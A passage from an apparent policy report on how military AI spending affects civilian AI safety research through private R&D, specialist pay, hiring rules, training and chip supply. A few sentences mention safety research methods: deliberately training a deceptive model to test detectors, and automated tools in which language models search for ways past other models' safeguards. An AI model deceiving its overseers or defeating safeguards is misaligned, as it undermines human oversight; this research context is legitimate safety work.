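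The French data weakly suggest that rivals of subsidised firms did less research. For defence subsidies alone, the elasticity is 0.37 for the funded firm but only 0.15 for its industry as a whole. Moretti and colleagues note that industry effects can be smaller than firm effects if competitors free-ride on the funded firm's work and do less themselves. However, the firm-level figure is too imprecise to establish this, and for public subsidies of all kinds, the industry elasticity is larger than the firm elasticity.

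Another test compares American states. Pallante, Russo and Roventini (2020), in *Does public R&D funding crowd-in private R&D investment?*, used data from 1968 to 2017 and relied on some states being much more exposed to defence spending than others. When the national defence R&D budget rises, military research grows far more as a share of California's economy than of Michigan's. The researchers predicted the change in each state's funding from its usual sensitivity to the national total.

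Over four or five years, 1% more defence R&D in a state led to 0.11% to 0.14% more private R&D. There was no statistically significant effect over two or three years, perhaps because research projects take several years to plan and staff. These elasticities are much smaller than 0.5, but private R&D in the data is about five times as large as defence R&D, so each defence dollar led to 57 to 72 cents more private R&D, close to the aerospace estimate.

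A weakness of comparing states is that it removes anything that affects the whole country in a given year, such as a nationwide rise in engineers' pay. Also, if a military build-up moved research from Michigan to California, California would show a gain even though the national total hadn't changed.

### Does private research mean civilian research?

Private R&D in these studies is research that firms pay for, and some of it is military. An aircraft company, for example, may spend its own money developing a fighter that it hopes to sell to the air force. Pallante and colleagues mention that the Pentagon also helped fund contractors' "independent" R&D through overhead payments in its purchasing contracts. They got similar results after accounting for purchases other than R&D, but this check does not identify which private projects were civilian.

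Firms seem to spend more of their own money on defence research when it might lead to a military sale. Belenzon and Cioaca found that the crowding-in effect of US government R&D contracts weakened over time as the government increasingly separated those contracts from later purchases. If firms invest partly to win the production order, some of the extra research in the older studies was preparation for further military work. By this measure, an AI company's own spending on adapting a model for battlefield planning would count as crowding in, even if the company moved civilian researchers onto the project.

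More spending may also raise researchers' pay without increasing their number, as Goolsbee argued about federal R&D. In the 2019 draft, Moretti and colleagues concluded that the extra spending reflected a real increase in R&D activity, because employment of R&D staff rose and pay rose only a little. They are more cautious in the 2021 revision, where they find a similar pattern for French industries using the instrument but call the corresponding estimates for OECD countries and French firms too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

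Even a real increase in one industry's R&D staff can take workers from elsewhere. Moretti and colleagues suggest that R&D workers may find it easy to move to the affected industry from other industries or countries. This is crowding in for the industry that gains the workers, but crowding out for the employers that lose them. A small field that shares its skills with a defence industry could easily lose workers this way.

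Pallante and colleagues come closest to testing the occupations that matter for AI. Using data from 1999 to 2018, they estimated how employment in different research-related jobs responded to 1% more defence R&D in a state:

| Occupation | Change after two years | Change after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | +0.05% | +0.07% |
| Computer occupations | −0.06% (not significant) | −0.01% (not significant) |
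| Life scientists | +0.08% (not significant) | +0.08% (not significant) |
| Physical scientists | −0.07% (significant only at the 10% level) | +0.02% (not significant) |

Only engineers show a clear gain, and many of them work in fields close to defence, such as aerospace and electrical engineering. The computing figures are too uncertain to show whether there was a loss. They also count everyone in the occupation, whether they work for a weapons maker or a bank. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people who build and test AI models would gain as engineers did.

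### Do the gains last?

Longer studies disagree about what happens after the first few years. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the American economy from 1948 to 2021. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress made 257 large changes to research funding at the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They excluded 46 changes that responded to recessions, inflation or similar short-term conditions, and tracked the economy for 15 years after each of the others.

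They measured R&D capital, the accumulated value of past research minus the part that has become outdated. For each extra dollar of defence R&D capital at its peak, private R&D capital rose by as much as 85 cents after about five years. It eventually fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. A study covering only the first five years would therefore find strong crowding in and miss the later crowding out.

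Civilian government research added less to private R&D capital, at most 20 cents per dollar, but it raised productivity more. An increase in civilian funding large enough to raise total government R&D capital by 1% eventually increased business productivity by about 0.2%, with clear effects after 8 to 15 years. It also led to more science and engineering doctorates, more researchers for a time, and more valuable patents.

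Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity benefit from defence R&D. In their main analysis, productivity was higher two to eight years after an increase in defence R&D, but the gain then disappeared. They suggest that classification may have limited the spread of knowledge, or that the benefits of defence research take longer than 15 years to appear. Their estimates of defence R&D's direct contribution to productivity varied so much between versions of the analysis that they called them inconclusive.

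Moretti and colleagues are more positive about productivity, though the effect is small. They estimate that raising defence R&D by one percentage point of an industry's value added increases annual productivity growth from 0.98% to 1.06%. After the 2001 attacks, US defence R&D rose from 0.45% to 0.60% of GDP by 2004, which on their estimates added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That calculation holds taxes constant, but they warn that governments must pay for the research by raising taxes or cutting something else. They also note that they did not compare defence R&D with other public research.

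These productivity results conflict less than they first appear to, because Moretti and colleagues measured effects over a short period, and Fieldhouse and Mertens also found a temporary gain. The studies disagree more about when private research responds. Kraemer, Tomasone and Calò, in *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending*, studied European and other OECD countries, excluding the United States, using data from as early as 1981. They found no significant effect in the first years, then a rise that peaked around the ninth year, about when the American gains were fading or had reversed. The rise was stronger in countries that were already leading innovators.

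Kraemer and colleagues express their results as the response to a one-off increase of 1% of GDP. This is larger than the whole defence R&D budget of the US or France, which averaged 0.58% and 0.28% of GDP in the data of Moretti and colleagues. Kraemer and colleagues also assume that defence R&D budgets do not respond to economic conditions, and they say this may need more work.

The clearest dissent is *The impact of public R&D expenditure on business R&D* (Guellec and Van Pottelsberghe De La Potterie, 2003), which covers 17 OECD countries over about two decades. It found that government funding of firms' R&D generally increased what firms spent themselves, but not when the funding was for defence. It also found that defence research in public laboratories and universities reduced private R&D, while civilian public research had no effect.

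The studies may conflict partly because they examined different kinds of public money. Moretti and colleagues counted government-funded R&D only when firms carried it out. When they added public funding for universities, government laboratories and other non-business bodies, that funding had no significant effect on private R&D, but they did not separate out defence funding. The negative result for defence laboratories and universities is therefore still a warning, especially for AI, where defence ministries fund both. Guellec and Van Pottelsberghe De La Potterie also tried to measure the net effect on whole economies, which would include losses in industries that received no defence money.

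| Study | Where and when | Effect on private R&D | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues, industries | OECD, 1987–2009 | about 5% more for 10% more public R&D in firms | next year |
| Moretti and colleagues, firms | France, 1980–2015 | 1.2% more for 10% more public subsidies | next year |
| Pallante and colleagues | US states, 1968–2017 | 1.1% to 1.4% more for 10% more defence R&D | four to five years |
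| Fieldhouse and Mertens | United States, 1948–2021 | capital up by as much as 85 cents per defence dollar, later down by as much as 88 cents | peak at about five years |
| Kraemer and colleagues | EU and OECD without the US, 1981–2022 | a rise larger than the original spending | peak at about nine years |
| Guellec and Van Pottelsberghe De La Potterie | 17 OECD countries, about two decades | no boost from defence funding of firms; a loss from defence research in public laboratories and universities | not separated here |

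Together, these results make it unlikely that defence R&D has generally displaced an equal amount of private R&D within a few years. They don't support a single figure for the gain or a confident claim that it lasts.

Guellec and Van Pottelsberghe De La Potterie also found that firms responded more to public support when it was stable, because they did not invest in additional R&D if they doubted that the support would last. This matters for the 2027 US budget because most of the Pentagon's AI and drone request depended on a reconciliation bill that Congress had not passed. A company might hire a few people in the hope of winning such money, but it has little reason to build a laboratory.

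### Did other public research lose its funding?

A civilian testing institute depends on the public budget, so it matters whether defence research has taken money from civilian agencies. There is little sign that it has in the United States. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in US defence R&D funding had no large negative effect on civilian agencies' R&D spending, and that health research and NASA received somewhat more. Civilian government R&D capital rose by as much as 93 cents for each extra dollar of defence R&D capital.

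Moretti and colleagues found something similar across the OECD. When predicted defence R&D rose in an industry, total government-funded R&D in that industry also rose, so any cuts to civilian support there offset at most part of the increase.

This fits the forecast in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* that growth in defence research would raise other research funding too. One explanation is that the same events drive both. For example, the Soviet launch of Sputnik made the United States worry about missiles and also led it to create NASA, a civilian agency.

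But the result concerns very large sums. A legislature could increase health research by billions and close a small AI institute in the same year, and the national figures would still show civilian research growing. A government under pressure to cut its deficit might also depart from the past pattern.

### What kind of research did defence pay for?

Defence money has changed what researchers work on as well as how much research they do. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's US data, up to 66 cents of each extra defence R&D dollar went to development, the work of designing or improving particular products. Of each extra civilian dollar, up to 32 cents went to basic research and 20 cents to applied research. Basic research tends to have more uses outside the project that paid for it. An AI programme that followed the old defence pattern would spend most of its money on making particular systems work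 and relatively little on understanding why models fail.

The best-known example of military research with lasting effects comes from the Second World War. In 1941 the Roosevelt administration created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid universities and companies to work on weapons, medicine, communications and other wartime needs. Pallante and colleagues credit OSRD funding with major advances in antibiotics, atomic energy and computing, and with helping to create a national network of laboratories.

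According to Pallante and colleagues, *Inventing the endless frontier* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) found that OSRD's wartime funding had long-lasting effects on the direction of American patenting and the growth of regional technology clusters. This supports the idea that defence money can build capacity that outlives the programme. It also means that the military's choice of subjects influenced civilian invention for years. OSRD funded medicine as well as weapons, so its record may overstate the benefits of a programme with narrower aims.

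Military choices have sometimes pushed civilian technology in a worse direction. Citing earlier historical research, Pallante and colleagues write that military priorities drew R&D away from the most promising technical paths in two cases. The US Navy concentrated on light-water nuclear reactors, and the Air Force funded a particular approach to automatic machine tools. Useful spin-offs could also be slow to arrive. The microwave oven, which came from radar, took about 20 years to reach the market.

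One way to reduce the risk that the military chooses a poor research problem is to let researchers suggest it. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied an Air Force reform that let firms in a small-business programme propose their own ideas, where previously the military had specified the topic. According to Pallante and colleagues' summary of the paper, the reform followed a long period in which US defence R&D had become concentrated in a few large contractors whose rate of innovation was falling. For civilian safety work, an open call would at least allow a small testing company to offer a method that it could also sell or publish elsewhere, which it would have less chance of doing under a specification for one classified system.

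Secrecy can prevent even well-chosen research from helping civilians. Fieldhouse and Mertens point out that civilian agencies often try to spread what they learn, and that NASA and the National Institutes of Health run programmes to do this. Defence agencies have good reasons to keep their findings secret. Secrecy is therefore a plausible explanation for the weaker long-term results of defence R&D. The difference between basic research and product development could also explain them, and Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates cannot separate the two explanations.

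The international results of Moretti and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that publication matters. When one country's government funded more R&D in an industry, firms in the same industry in similar countries generally spent more on R&D too. Extra private R&D abroad either had no effect on firms' R&D spending or reduced it. Moretti and colleagues suggest that publicly funded research may be more basic, or may come with a duty to publish. If openness does explain the difference, a classified AI programme should encourage less private R&D in other countries than past public R&D did on average.

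### From whole industries to one small field

An industry can do more research while one field within it does less. The rough figures given earlier were 519,000 AI builders in the United States and 2,000 safety workers worldwide. If military spending led American civilian employers to hire 1% more AI builders, they would add about 5,200 jobs. Even if all 2,000 safety jobs disappeared, total employment would rise by about 3,200, and an economist using industry data would correctly report crowding in.

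The studies also leave out most of the organisations that do independent safety work, because the OECD and French figures for private R&D cover firms, not government institutes or universities. The figures would include safety teams at AI companies, but without separating them from product teams. The French firms that received defence subsidies also worked mostly in fields other than AI. Aerospace and related transport received €31 billion of the €57 billion of defence subsidies in the data, while only 115 software and data firms received any over 36 years.

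A deeper difficulty is that the main reasons for crowding in depend on firms expecting to earn money. Shared laboratories and training lead a firm to start a new project only if the firm has something to sell. Moretti and colleagues add that public money can help a firm that has a promising project but cannot borrow enough to pay for it.

Much safety work has no such project waiting. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon protects people who will never buy the model or pay for the test. A cheaper test lets an existing institute do more with its budget but does not create a customer. Someone still has to fund it, usually a government, a charity or an AI company worried about its reputation or the law.

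Some safety work has customers. A hospital or an army, for example, may pay for evidence that a diagnostic model is reliable. This suggests that military spending is more likely to encourage private work on reliability than work on dangers that fall mainly on the public, but none of these studies tested that.

If defence hiring raises specialists' pay, firms doing ordinary commercial research are more likely than non-profits to recover the extra cost through new sales. It is therefore risky to apply the average gain in private R&D to AI safety, where the same military spending could raise costs but bring much less of the gain.

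## Does defence hiring draw specialists away from safety work?

If government research spending raises researchers' pay, safety organisations on fixed budgets lose staff. Goolsbee (1998) used the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey, to compare scientists' and engineers' pay with federal research spending. He found that higher spending raised their pay significantly, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

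Goolsbee argues that most research spending goes on salaries, and that higher pay does little to increase the number of research workers. A government that spends more therefore gets some new research, but it also pays more for research that people were already doing. He concludes that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. An error of that size would arise if 23 to 33 cents of each extra research dollar went into higher pay but economists counted the whole dollar as new research.

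The 2019 version of the study by Moretti and colleagues seems to contradict this. When public funding of an industry's research rose by 10%, the industry's research staff grew by 5.6% across OECD countries and by 3.9% in France. In individual French firms, research staff grew by 1.1%. The average pay of research staff rose too little to distinguish from no change. The OECD staffing estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 12%, but the French estimates are more precise.

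### How can both findings be true?

Goolsbee studied pay across whole occupations, while Moretti and colleagues studied the industry or firm that received the money. Suppose a country has 200,000 researchers, 10,000 of them in aerospace, and 500 move into aerospace from other industries. The number of researchers in aerospace grows by 5%, and the number in all other industries falls by about 0.3%. An economist who studied only aerospace would conclude that researchers were easy to find, even though the country had no more of them.

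The timing supports the same conclusion, because Moretti and colleagues measured staffing one year after the money arrived. Few new students could have trained by then, so most of the extra staff must have come from other employers, other kinds of work or other countries. New graduates could add to the total only over a longer period.

Their French analysis, like the comparison of American states, cannot detect a nationwide rise in pay.

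Average pay can also hide a rise. If a laboratory with 100 researchers on $100,000 each gives them all a 4% rise and hires ten juniors at $60,000, the average stays at $100,000, although every experienced researcher now costs more. Moretti and colleagues calculated average pay by dividing staff costs by staff numbers, so their data could contain cases like this.

### Who can outbid whom?

Job adverts give a rough idea of which employers could outbid others for specialists in 2026. OpenAI, an AI company, advertises for safety researchers in *Researcher, Alignment Science* and *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. METR, a non-profit, advertises in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. Anduril, an American defence technology company, offers the same pay in *Research Engineer, Machine Learning* and *Machine Learning Research Engineer* (2026).

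The main US civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its pay figures come from NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026). The figures for the Pentagon's own recruits are those MeriTalk reported for War Force, a 2026 campaign to hire software engineers for the armed forces. The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert and from the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute whose missions include defence and national security.

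| Employer | Job | Advertised pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Security engineer | $328,000–$579,000 |
| OpenAI | Frontier risk researcher | $295,000–$445,000 plus equity |
| METR | Researcher | $250,000–$450,000, more for exceptional people |
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | $250,000–$445,000 plus equity |
| Anduril | Machine-learning research engineer | $220,000–$292,000 plus equity |
| Pentagon (War Force) | Software engineer | $125,776–$197,200 |
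| CAISI | Research scientist | $121,785–$197,200 |
| AI Security Institute | Research scientist or engineer | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Researcher | £96,000–£115,000 |

On salary alone, Anduril is badly placed to recruit from OpenAI or METR, whose top research salaries are more than 50% higher. METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI laboratories, and the advertised salaries support this. However, a stake in Anduril might turn out to be worth more than the difference in salary, and METR, as a non-profit, has no shares to offer.

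CAISI is much more exposed to competition from defence companies. The lowest salary in Anduril's range is $22,800 above the highest in CAISI's. But OpenAI's lowest is $52,800 above CAISI's highest, so CAISI would have trouble keeping people even if no defence company were hiring. The Pentagon's own posts offer little competition on pay, since War Force and CAISI have the same maximum salary.

Despite its large budget, the military evidently can't always match market pay for its uniformed specialists either. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*, described troops in cyber jobs who expected to lose money under a new incentive scheme. Days before the scheme was due to start, the Pentagon postponed the cuts by letting the services keep their old payments for a year.

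Civil-service pay scales hinder safety institutes' hiring more than anything the Pentagon offers, and governments can change those scales. The UK institute pays its most senior researchers a base salary of £74,605 plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which it can add because the posts fall outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. Without the allowance, these researchers would earn less than the Turing Institute's minimum. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to their pensions, or about £21,600.

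### Where do safety staff come from, and where do they go?

There is less evidence on job moves than on pay. The UK institute tells applicants that their colleagues will include former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some people have taken jobs that pay at most £145,000 when American companies advertise three times that figure in dollars. The institute offers them access to unreleased models, freedom from product deadlines and direct access to ministers, which a weapons company would find hard to match.

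Senior staff have also left AISI, whose *Careers* page carries endorsements from Geoffrey Irving, "Former Chief Scientist", and Yarin Gal, "Former Research Director". OpenAI looks for at least two years' experience in AI safety when it recruits for its frontier risk team, and most people with that experience already work for another safety employer. Companies therefore compete for the experienced staff of institutes and non-profits, whether or not the Pentagon is hiring.

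The departures from company safety teams that made the news in 2026 had little to do with defence. In February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers had quit OpenAI and Anthropic with warnings about AI's risks. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought AI could cause human extinction, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, citing a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

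These cases are a biased sample because researchers who resign in protest want publicity, while those who take jobs on classified programmes may not be free to describe them. The cases still show that safety teams can lose people for reasons other than military hiring, so a count of departures might overstate how many people it draws away.

CAISI has trouble recruiting. NIST filled its research scientist post under direct-hire authority, which lets managers appoint qualified people without ranking every applicant when an agency has a "severe shortage of candidates". But the shortage wording applies to whole occupations and does not identify a cause, and faster hiring does not raise pay. Federal employment conditions may also deter some candidates. New employees must take a drug test and disclose their personal finances, and they may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job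 ends unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest.

### Citizenship and security clearance

Many specialists cannot take a defence job, however much it pays. War Force accepts only US citizens who can obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance, according to the US Office of Personnel Management. Anduril requires its machine-learning engineers to be eligible for a Secret clearance. The Pentagon therefore mostly cannot hire Indian or French nationals who work as researchers in California, and employers that can hire foreigners need not compete with defence for them.

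The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. CAISI seems much more restricted, since a job site's copy of NIST's listing for an *AI Standards Architect* marks the post as open only to US citizens. If its other posts have the same restriction, CAISI recruits from almost the same group as the Pentagon.

Defence and safety work overlap most in AI evaluations related to national security. For one post on the hacking abilities of AI models, NIST sought someone with knowledge of "offensive tradecraft", from finding software flaws to building attacks that exploit them. Military cyber units want the same skills. Another NIST vacancy is for national-security evaluations of biological AI models.

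Britain has this overlap too, despite its more open rules. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* reproduces an advert for a chemical and biological post at the UK institute that requires Developed Vetting, a high level of clearance largely limited to UK nationals. Applicants usually need ten or more years of residence, compared with two or more for the lower levels, so fellowships and visa schemes cannot quickly increase the number of eligible people. An institute that loses a cleared biologist to a defence laboratory may have to recruit a replacement from the same small group of cleared specialists.

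Clearance rules therefore protect only some safety work from defence competition. Defence recruiters will almost certainly consider an evaluator who knows how to build a cyberweapon, but they may never consider someone who studies whether chatbots deceive their users.

### Do objections to military work protect safety research?

Some researchers refuse military work on principle, which could have the same effect as a citizenship rule. It is hard to say how many would refuse, because the best available survey evidence is about their employers. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of different sizes and then interviewed some of them. He asked how much they trusted the Defense Department to use AI ethically, how comfortable they were with lethal uses of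 their technology, and whether they feared military contracts would harm their image.

Bowne concluded that the firms found the department an attractive customer. Contract law and slow, rigid purchasing were among the main things holding them back. This is useful evidence about companies, but Bowne is a lawyer who has served in the US armed forces, and his respondents' firms stood to earn money from the contracts. An engineer asked to work on a targeting system may also feel differently from the executive who signed the deal.

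The difference matters because a company can move staff onto a military project without anyone changing employer. If better purchasing rules brought more AI firms into defence, researchers who objected would have to negotiate with their managers, and some might leave. A product engineer who left over a weapons contract and joined METR would add one person to civilian safety capacity, whereas a safety researcher's move, like Joe Benton's, would not change the total. No product engineer made such a move in the publicised 2026 departures described above, so there is little evidence yet that military contracts are bringing new people into civilian safety work.

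Objections to military work protect safety work less if the defence employer is willing and able to keep raising pay. Suppose 2,000 people work in AI safety, half of them would refuse military work at any salary, and defence wants to hire 500 of the 2,000. If the employer can keep raising its offer, it can still hire 500 from the other half. Safety work then loses as many people as it would have without the objections, though different people leave and defence has to pay them more. An employer with a fixed pay scale, such as War Force, has to leave posts empty or hire from outside the field, so safety work keeps some of the staff it would have lost.

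Objections to defence work also protect safety research unevenly. People who test models for cyber and biological dangers often chose work close to national security, and CAISI's cyber team already works with the US national security community. They are probably less likely to object than someone who studies honesty in chatbots. If so, objections and clearance rules both do less to keep these testers from moving to defence jobs.

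### How long does it take to train a replacement?

Job requirements are a better guide than course lengths to how long it takes to become a safety specialist. For its frontier risk team, OpenAI prefers people with at least four years of research engineering and two years in AI safety. Someone could reach that four years after finishing a degree by gaining both kinds of experience at once, or after six years by gaining them one after the other. NIST doesn't count education towards its CAISI research post. It asks for a year of specialised experience at the grade below, including peer-reviewed publications and experience of evaluating AI systems.

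A degree or short fellowship therefore brings people into the field but does not prepare them to replace its most senior researchers. Engineers with several years of experience are the quickest to train because they only need to learn the safety part. The UK institute hires juniors on salaries from £65,000 and can train them itself, but this takes senior staff time. If the field lost a senior researcher who supervises three fellows a year, it would have fifteen fewer trained juniors after five years, unless someone else supervised them.

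Civilian money pays for some of the early training. NIST's Professional Research Experience Program pays people at different career stages to work on its research. NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) is a post in applied AI security, and a similar NIST post in machine learning and robotics pays $75,000 to $85,000 and requires a bachelor's degree. The fellowships described earlier also provide early training.

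Defence trains people on a larger scale, though for its own purposes. The Pentagon has made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026). It had also launched a cyber apprenticeship programme before War Force began, according to CDO Magazine. Someone who learns to defend military networks against AI-driven attacks gains some of the skills that a civilian evaluator of hacking tools needs.

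War Force is mainly a way to hire people who are already trained. Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* reports that the campaign aims to hire hundreds of engineers, after the department's workforce shrank by nearly 11%. Some of the recruits may therefore only fill gaps. Their appointments last two years and can run to four. Civilian employers lose them for that time and may get them back with experience of running AI in difficult conditions.

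A related programme, US Tech Force, requires no degree or minimum work experience and pays $150,000 to $200,000 (Fortune, 2025). A beginner could earn at least $28,000 more than CAISI's minimum for a published researcher. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* describes a plan for about 1,000 fellows a year, in both civilian and defence agencies, on terms of one or two years. If 5% of each year's leavers went into AI evaluation, that would be 50 people, more than METR's entire staff in August 2026.

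The rules at the end of a defence fellowship will affect how many fellows move to civilian work. The Institute for Law & AI suggests arranging exchanges with private employers and giving fellows non-competitive eligibility, which lets them take a permanent federal job without open competition. CAISI could use this eligibility to recruit people the Pentagon had trained, although its pay would still be a problem. Defence scholarships for doctoral students also add to the supply of specialists for all employers, unless they bind students to a military laboratory, which keeps them from civilian employers for years.

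### Can AI make up for missing people?

AI systems do a growing share of research work, so a safety team may need fewer specialists. Suppose an evaluation takes 100 hours of human work, 60 of which go to writing code and running tests. If AI does that part and people spend 10 hours checking it, each evaluation needs only 50 hours of human work, and a team of 100 can do the work of 200. This gain is far larger than the loss if defence hiring raised pay by 3.6% and forced the team to let three or four people go.

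Losing evaluators to defence work still matters even if AI tools make the remaining ones more productive. With the same tools, 96 evaluators do 4% less than 100 would. Developers have these tools too, and if AI helps companies release models twice as often, evaluators need their whole productivity gain just to keep up.

AI eases the shortage of specialists more directly when an institute can use it to replace the ones it cannot hire. With good tools, a capable engineer who has never designed an evaluation might do work that used to need a veteran. In the labour-market model, this raises the supply elasticity, so each defence hire removes fewer civilian jobs. An institute could also spend part of its salary budget on AI agents, and its headcount would then fall by more than its output.

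Attacks on a model's safeguards look like a good candidate for automation. The UK institute's misuse team already builds tools in which language models search for ways past other models' protections, and these tools can try far more attacks than a person could. But the team was also advertising for research scientists whose job is "picking the questions, designing the experiments, and owning the conclusions". If those tasks take most of the remaining 50 hours, automating the code further will not help much. AI would have to do more of the design and judgement, and testers would then need some assurance that it didn't share the faults of the model under test.

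Work that requires a security clearance will probably change more slowly, because an institute needs both secure computers approved for the AI and cleared people to check the results. In other work, a team that relies on AI agents to run twice as many tests also needs more computing power, so it is more exposed to a rise in the price of compute, even though losing staff to defence recruiters would harm it less.

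## Does military demand for computing power leave less for safety researchers?

The Pentagon's planned AI data centres would probably reduce safety researchers' computing power by only a few per cent, and Congress had not funded them by December 2026. The computing power of a safety team inside an AI company depends far more on its share of the company's chips than on military demand. Small groups outside the companies are more vulnerable to a shortage because they rent compute at the current price and have little bargaining power.

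### What safety researchers use compute for

Evaluations take a lot of compute because models do not behave the same way every time. A model may fail to break into a test network nine times and succeed on the tenth, so evaluators have to repeat each task. If an evaluator runs each of 200 tasks 20 times under each of five sets of instructions, the suite takes 20,000 runs. At an illustrative $3 a run, the evaluation costs $60,000, and the evaluator has to pay again when the company releases a new version.

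Researchers who study a model's internals need its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and enough chips to hold them in memory while they record its computations. For a large model, even a small experiment can take a whole server.

Training usually takes even more computing power. To find out whether a test can catch a deceptive model, researchers may train one to deceive and then run the test on it. They also need an honest version for comparison, and often several of each.

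Company safety teams use their employer's chips. Other safety researchers have to rent compute, get a grant of free computing time from a company, or apply for time on a public machine. In a shortage, renters pay more immediately. Grants may shrink even if advertised prices stay the same, because giving away computing time costs a company more when it could sell that time than when its chips would be idle. Public machines don't become more expensive to use, but their queues get longer as researchers who can no longer afford to rent apply for time.

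### What the Pentagon asked for

News reports give three figures for the Pentagon's 2027 AI computing request: $46 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion. The $46 billion is the total and includes the other two, as the budget lines published by the Department of War show:

| Budget line | Request |
|---|---|
| Equipment, Office of the Secretary of Defense | $29.5 billion |
| Equipment, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2 billion |
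| Operations and maintenance, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion |
| Total for "sovereign AI infrastructure" | $46.0 billion |

The largest budget line matches the AI Arsenal initiative. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the initiative would build hardened data centres at several sites and fill them with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work. The buildings would meet the standard for handling highly classified intelligence. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, would get the rest of the money. The whole plan also includes computing centres near military commands abroad, portable units in containers, and some facilities that contractors own and operate.

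Only part of the $46 billion would therefore buy chips. Some of those chips would replace purchases that the armed forces would have made anyway, since the department wants to stop buying small, disconnected GPU clusters. The department calls its drone programme a "multi-year investment" but does not describe the AI infrastructure that way. However, secure data centres take years to build, so the department would probably not receive all the equipment in 2027.

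All $46 billion was in the reconciliation request that Congress had not passed. In November the House Armed Services chairman, Mike Rogers, said that any reconciliation bill would have to be "skinnied down" to cover the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran, Newsroom America reported. The White House's June request for emergency war funding included $67.1 billion for defence, but Lackey found no money in it set aside for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no details.

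The Senate's defence bill could fund only a small part of the plan. The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget. Of that, $40.6 billion is for new munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. That leaves at most about $13 billion for everything else, including drones. Even if all of it went to data centres, it would cover less than a third of the plan. The House bill would require scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026).

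### How much of the chip supply would that take?

The capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, up to $740 billion in 2026, gives a rough measure of the market. If chips make up the same fraction of military and commercial spending, the Pentagon's share of the combined total approximates its share of chip demand:

| Military spending in one year | Amount | Share of the combined total |
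|---|---|---|
| The whole request | $46 billion | 5.9% |
| The two equipment lines | $33.7 billion | 4.4% |
| The whole request, spread over five years | $9.2 billion | 1.2% |

The true share of world demand could be higher or lower, because the $740 billion includes some spending unrelated to AI but leaves out other American companies, all Chinese buyers and other governments. If only half of the four companies' spending went to AI and nobody else bought any chips, the whole request would equal 11% of one year's demand. The Pentagon would also spend more than a commercial buyer on secure buildings, so its share of the chips is probably lower than its share of the money.

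### What happens to prices when supply can't grow?

AI chips depend on a chain of suppliers. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, largely in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, packaging plants join the two, and the finished chips need a data centre with enough electricity. The scarcest of these limits how many chips can be put to use. If memory makers can supply enough memory for 10 million AI chips but packaging plants can finish only 8 million, buyers get 8 million, and making more memory doesn't raise that number.

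Compute showed signs of scarcity in 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic stated that demand for compute had historically exceeded its available capacity. Anthropic also reported buying most of its compute through multi-year commitments, well before using it. Such contracts partly protect a large company from a sudden military order for compute, but a university group that rents chips by the hour doesn't have that protection.

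We estimated earlier that $46 billion of military demand in one year would raise prices by about 4% if supply could grow a little. If supply could not grow at all and other buyers cut their purchases by only 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, prices would rise by about 12%, and a safety group on a fixed budget could buy 11% less compute. These elasticities are illustrative, but a weak response to price is plausible for a few months because commercial AI companies have been so eager for chips.

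In the longer term, military spending could increase the supply of computing power. The reconciliation request includes $23.6 billion for loans, purchase commitments and other help to defence suppliers, including those in microelectronics and secure chip packaging. Some of this would go to specialised parts, such as radiation-hardened chips, that are no use to safety researchers. A proposed $1 billion fund could also invest in AI hardware and power generation.

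But factories are slow to build, and their owners want to know that orders will continue. The Senate Appropriations Committee made this point about the defence request as a whole, arguing that one-time money weakens the "stable signals" that encourage private investment in production. A single $46 billion order could therefore raise prices without leading companies to build more packaging plants.

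### Can the Pentagon go to the front of the queue?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government put defence orders ahead of civilian ones. Under Commerce Department rules, a contract with a "DO" rating takes priority over unrated orders, and a "DX" rating, for the most urgent programmes, takes priority over both. Suppliers generally have to accept rated orders and delay other customers if necessary. The law protects them from liability for those delays.

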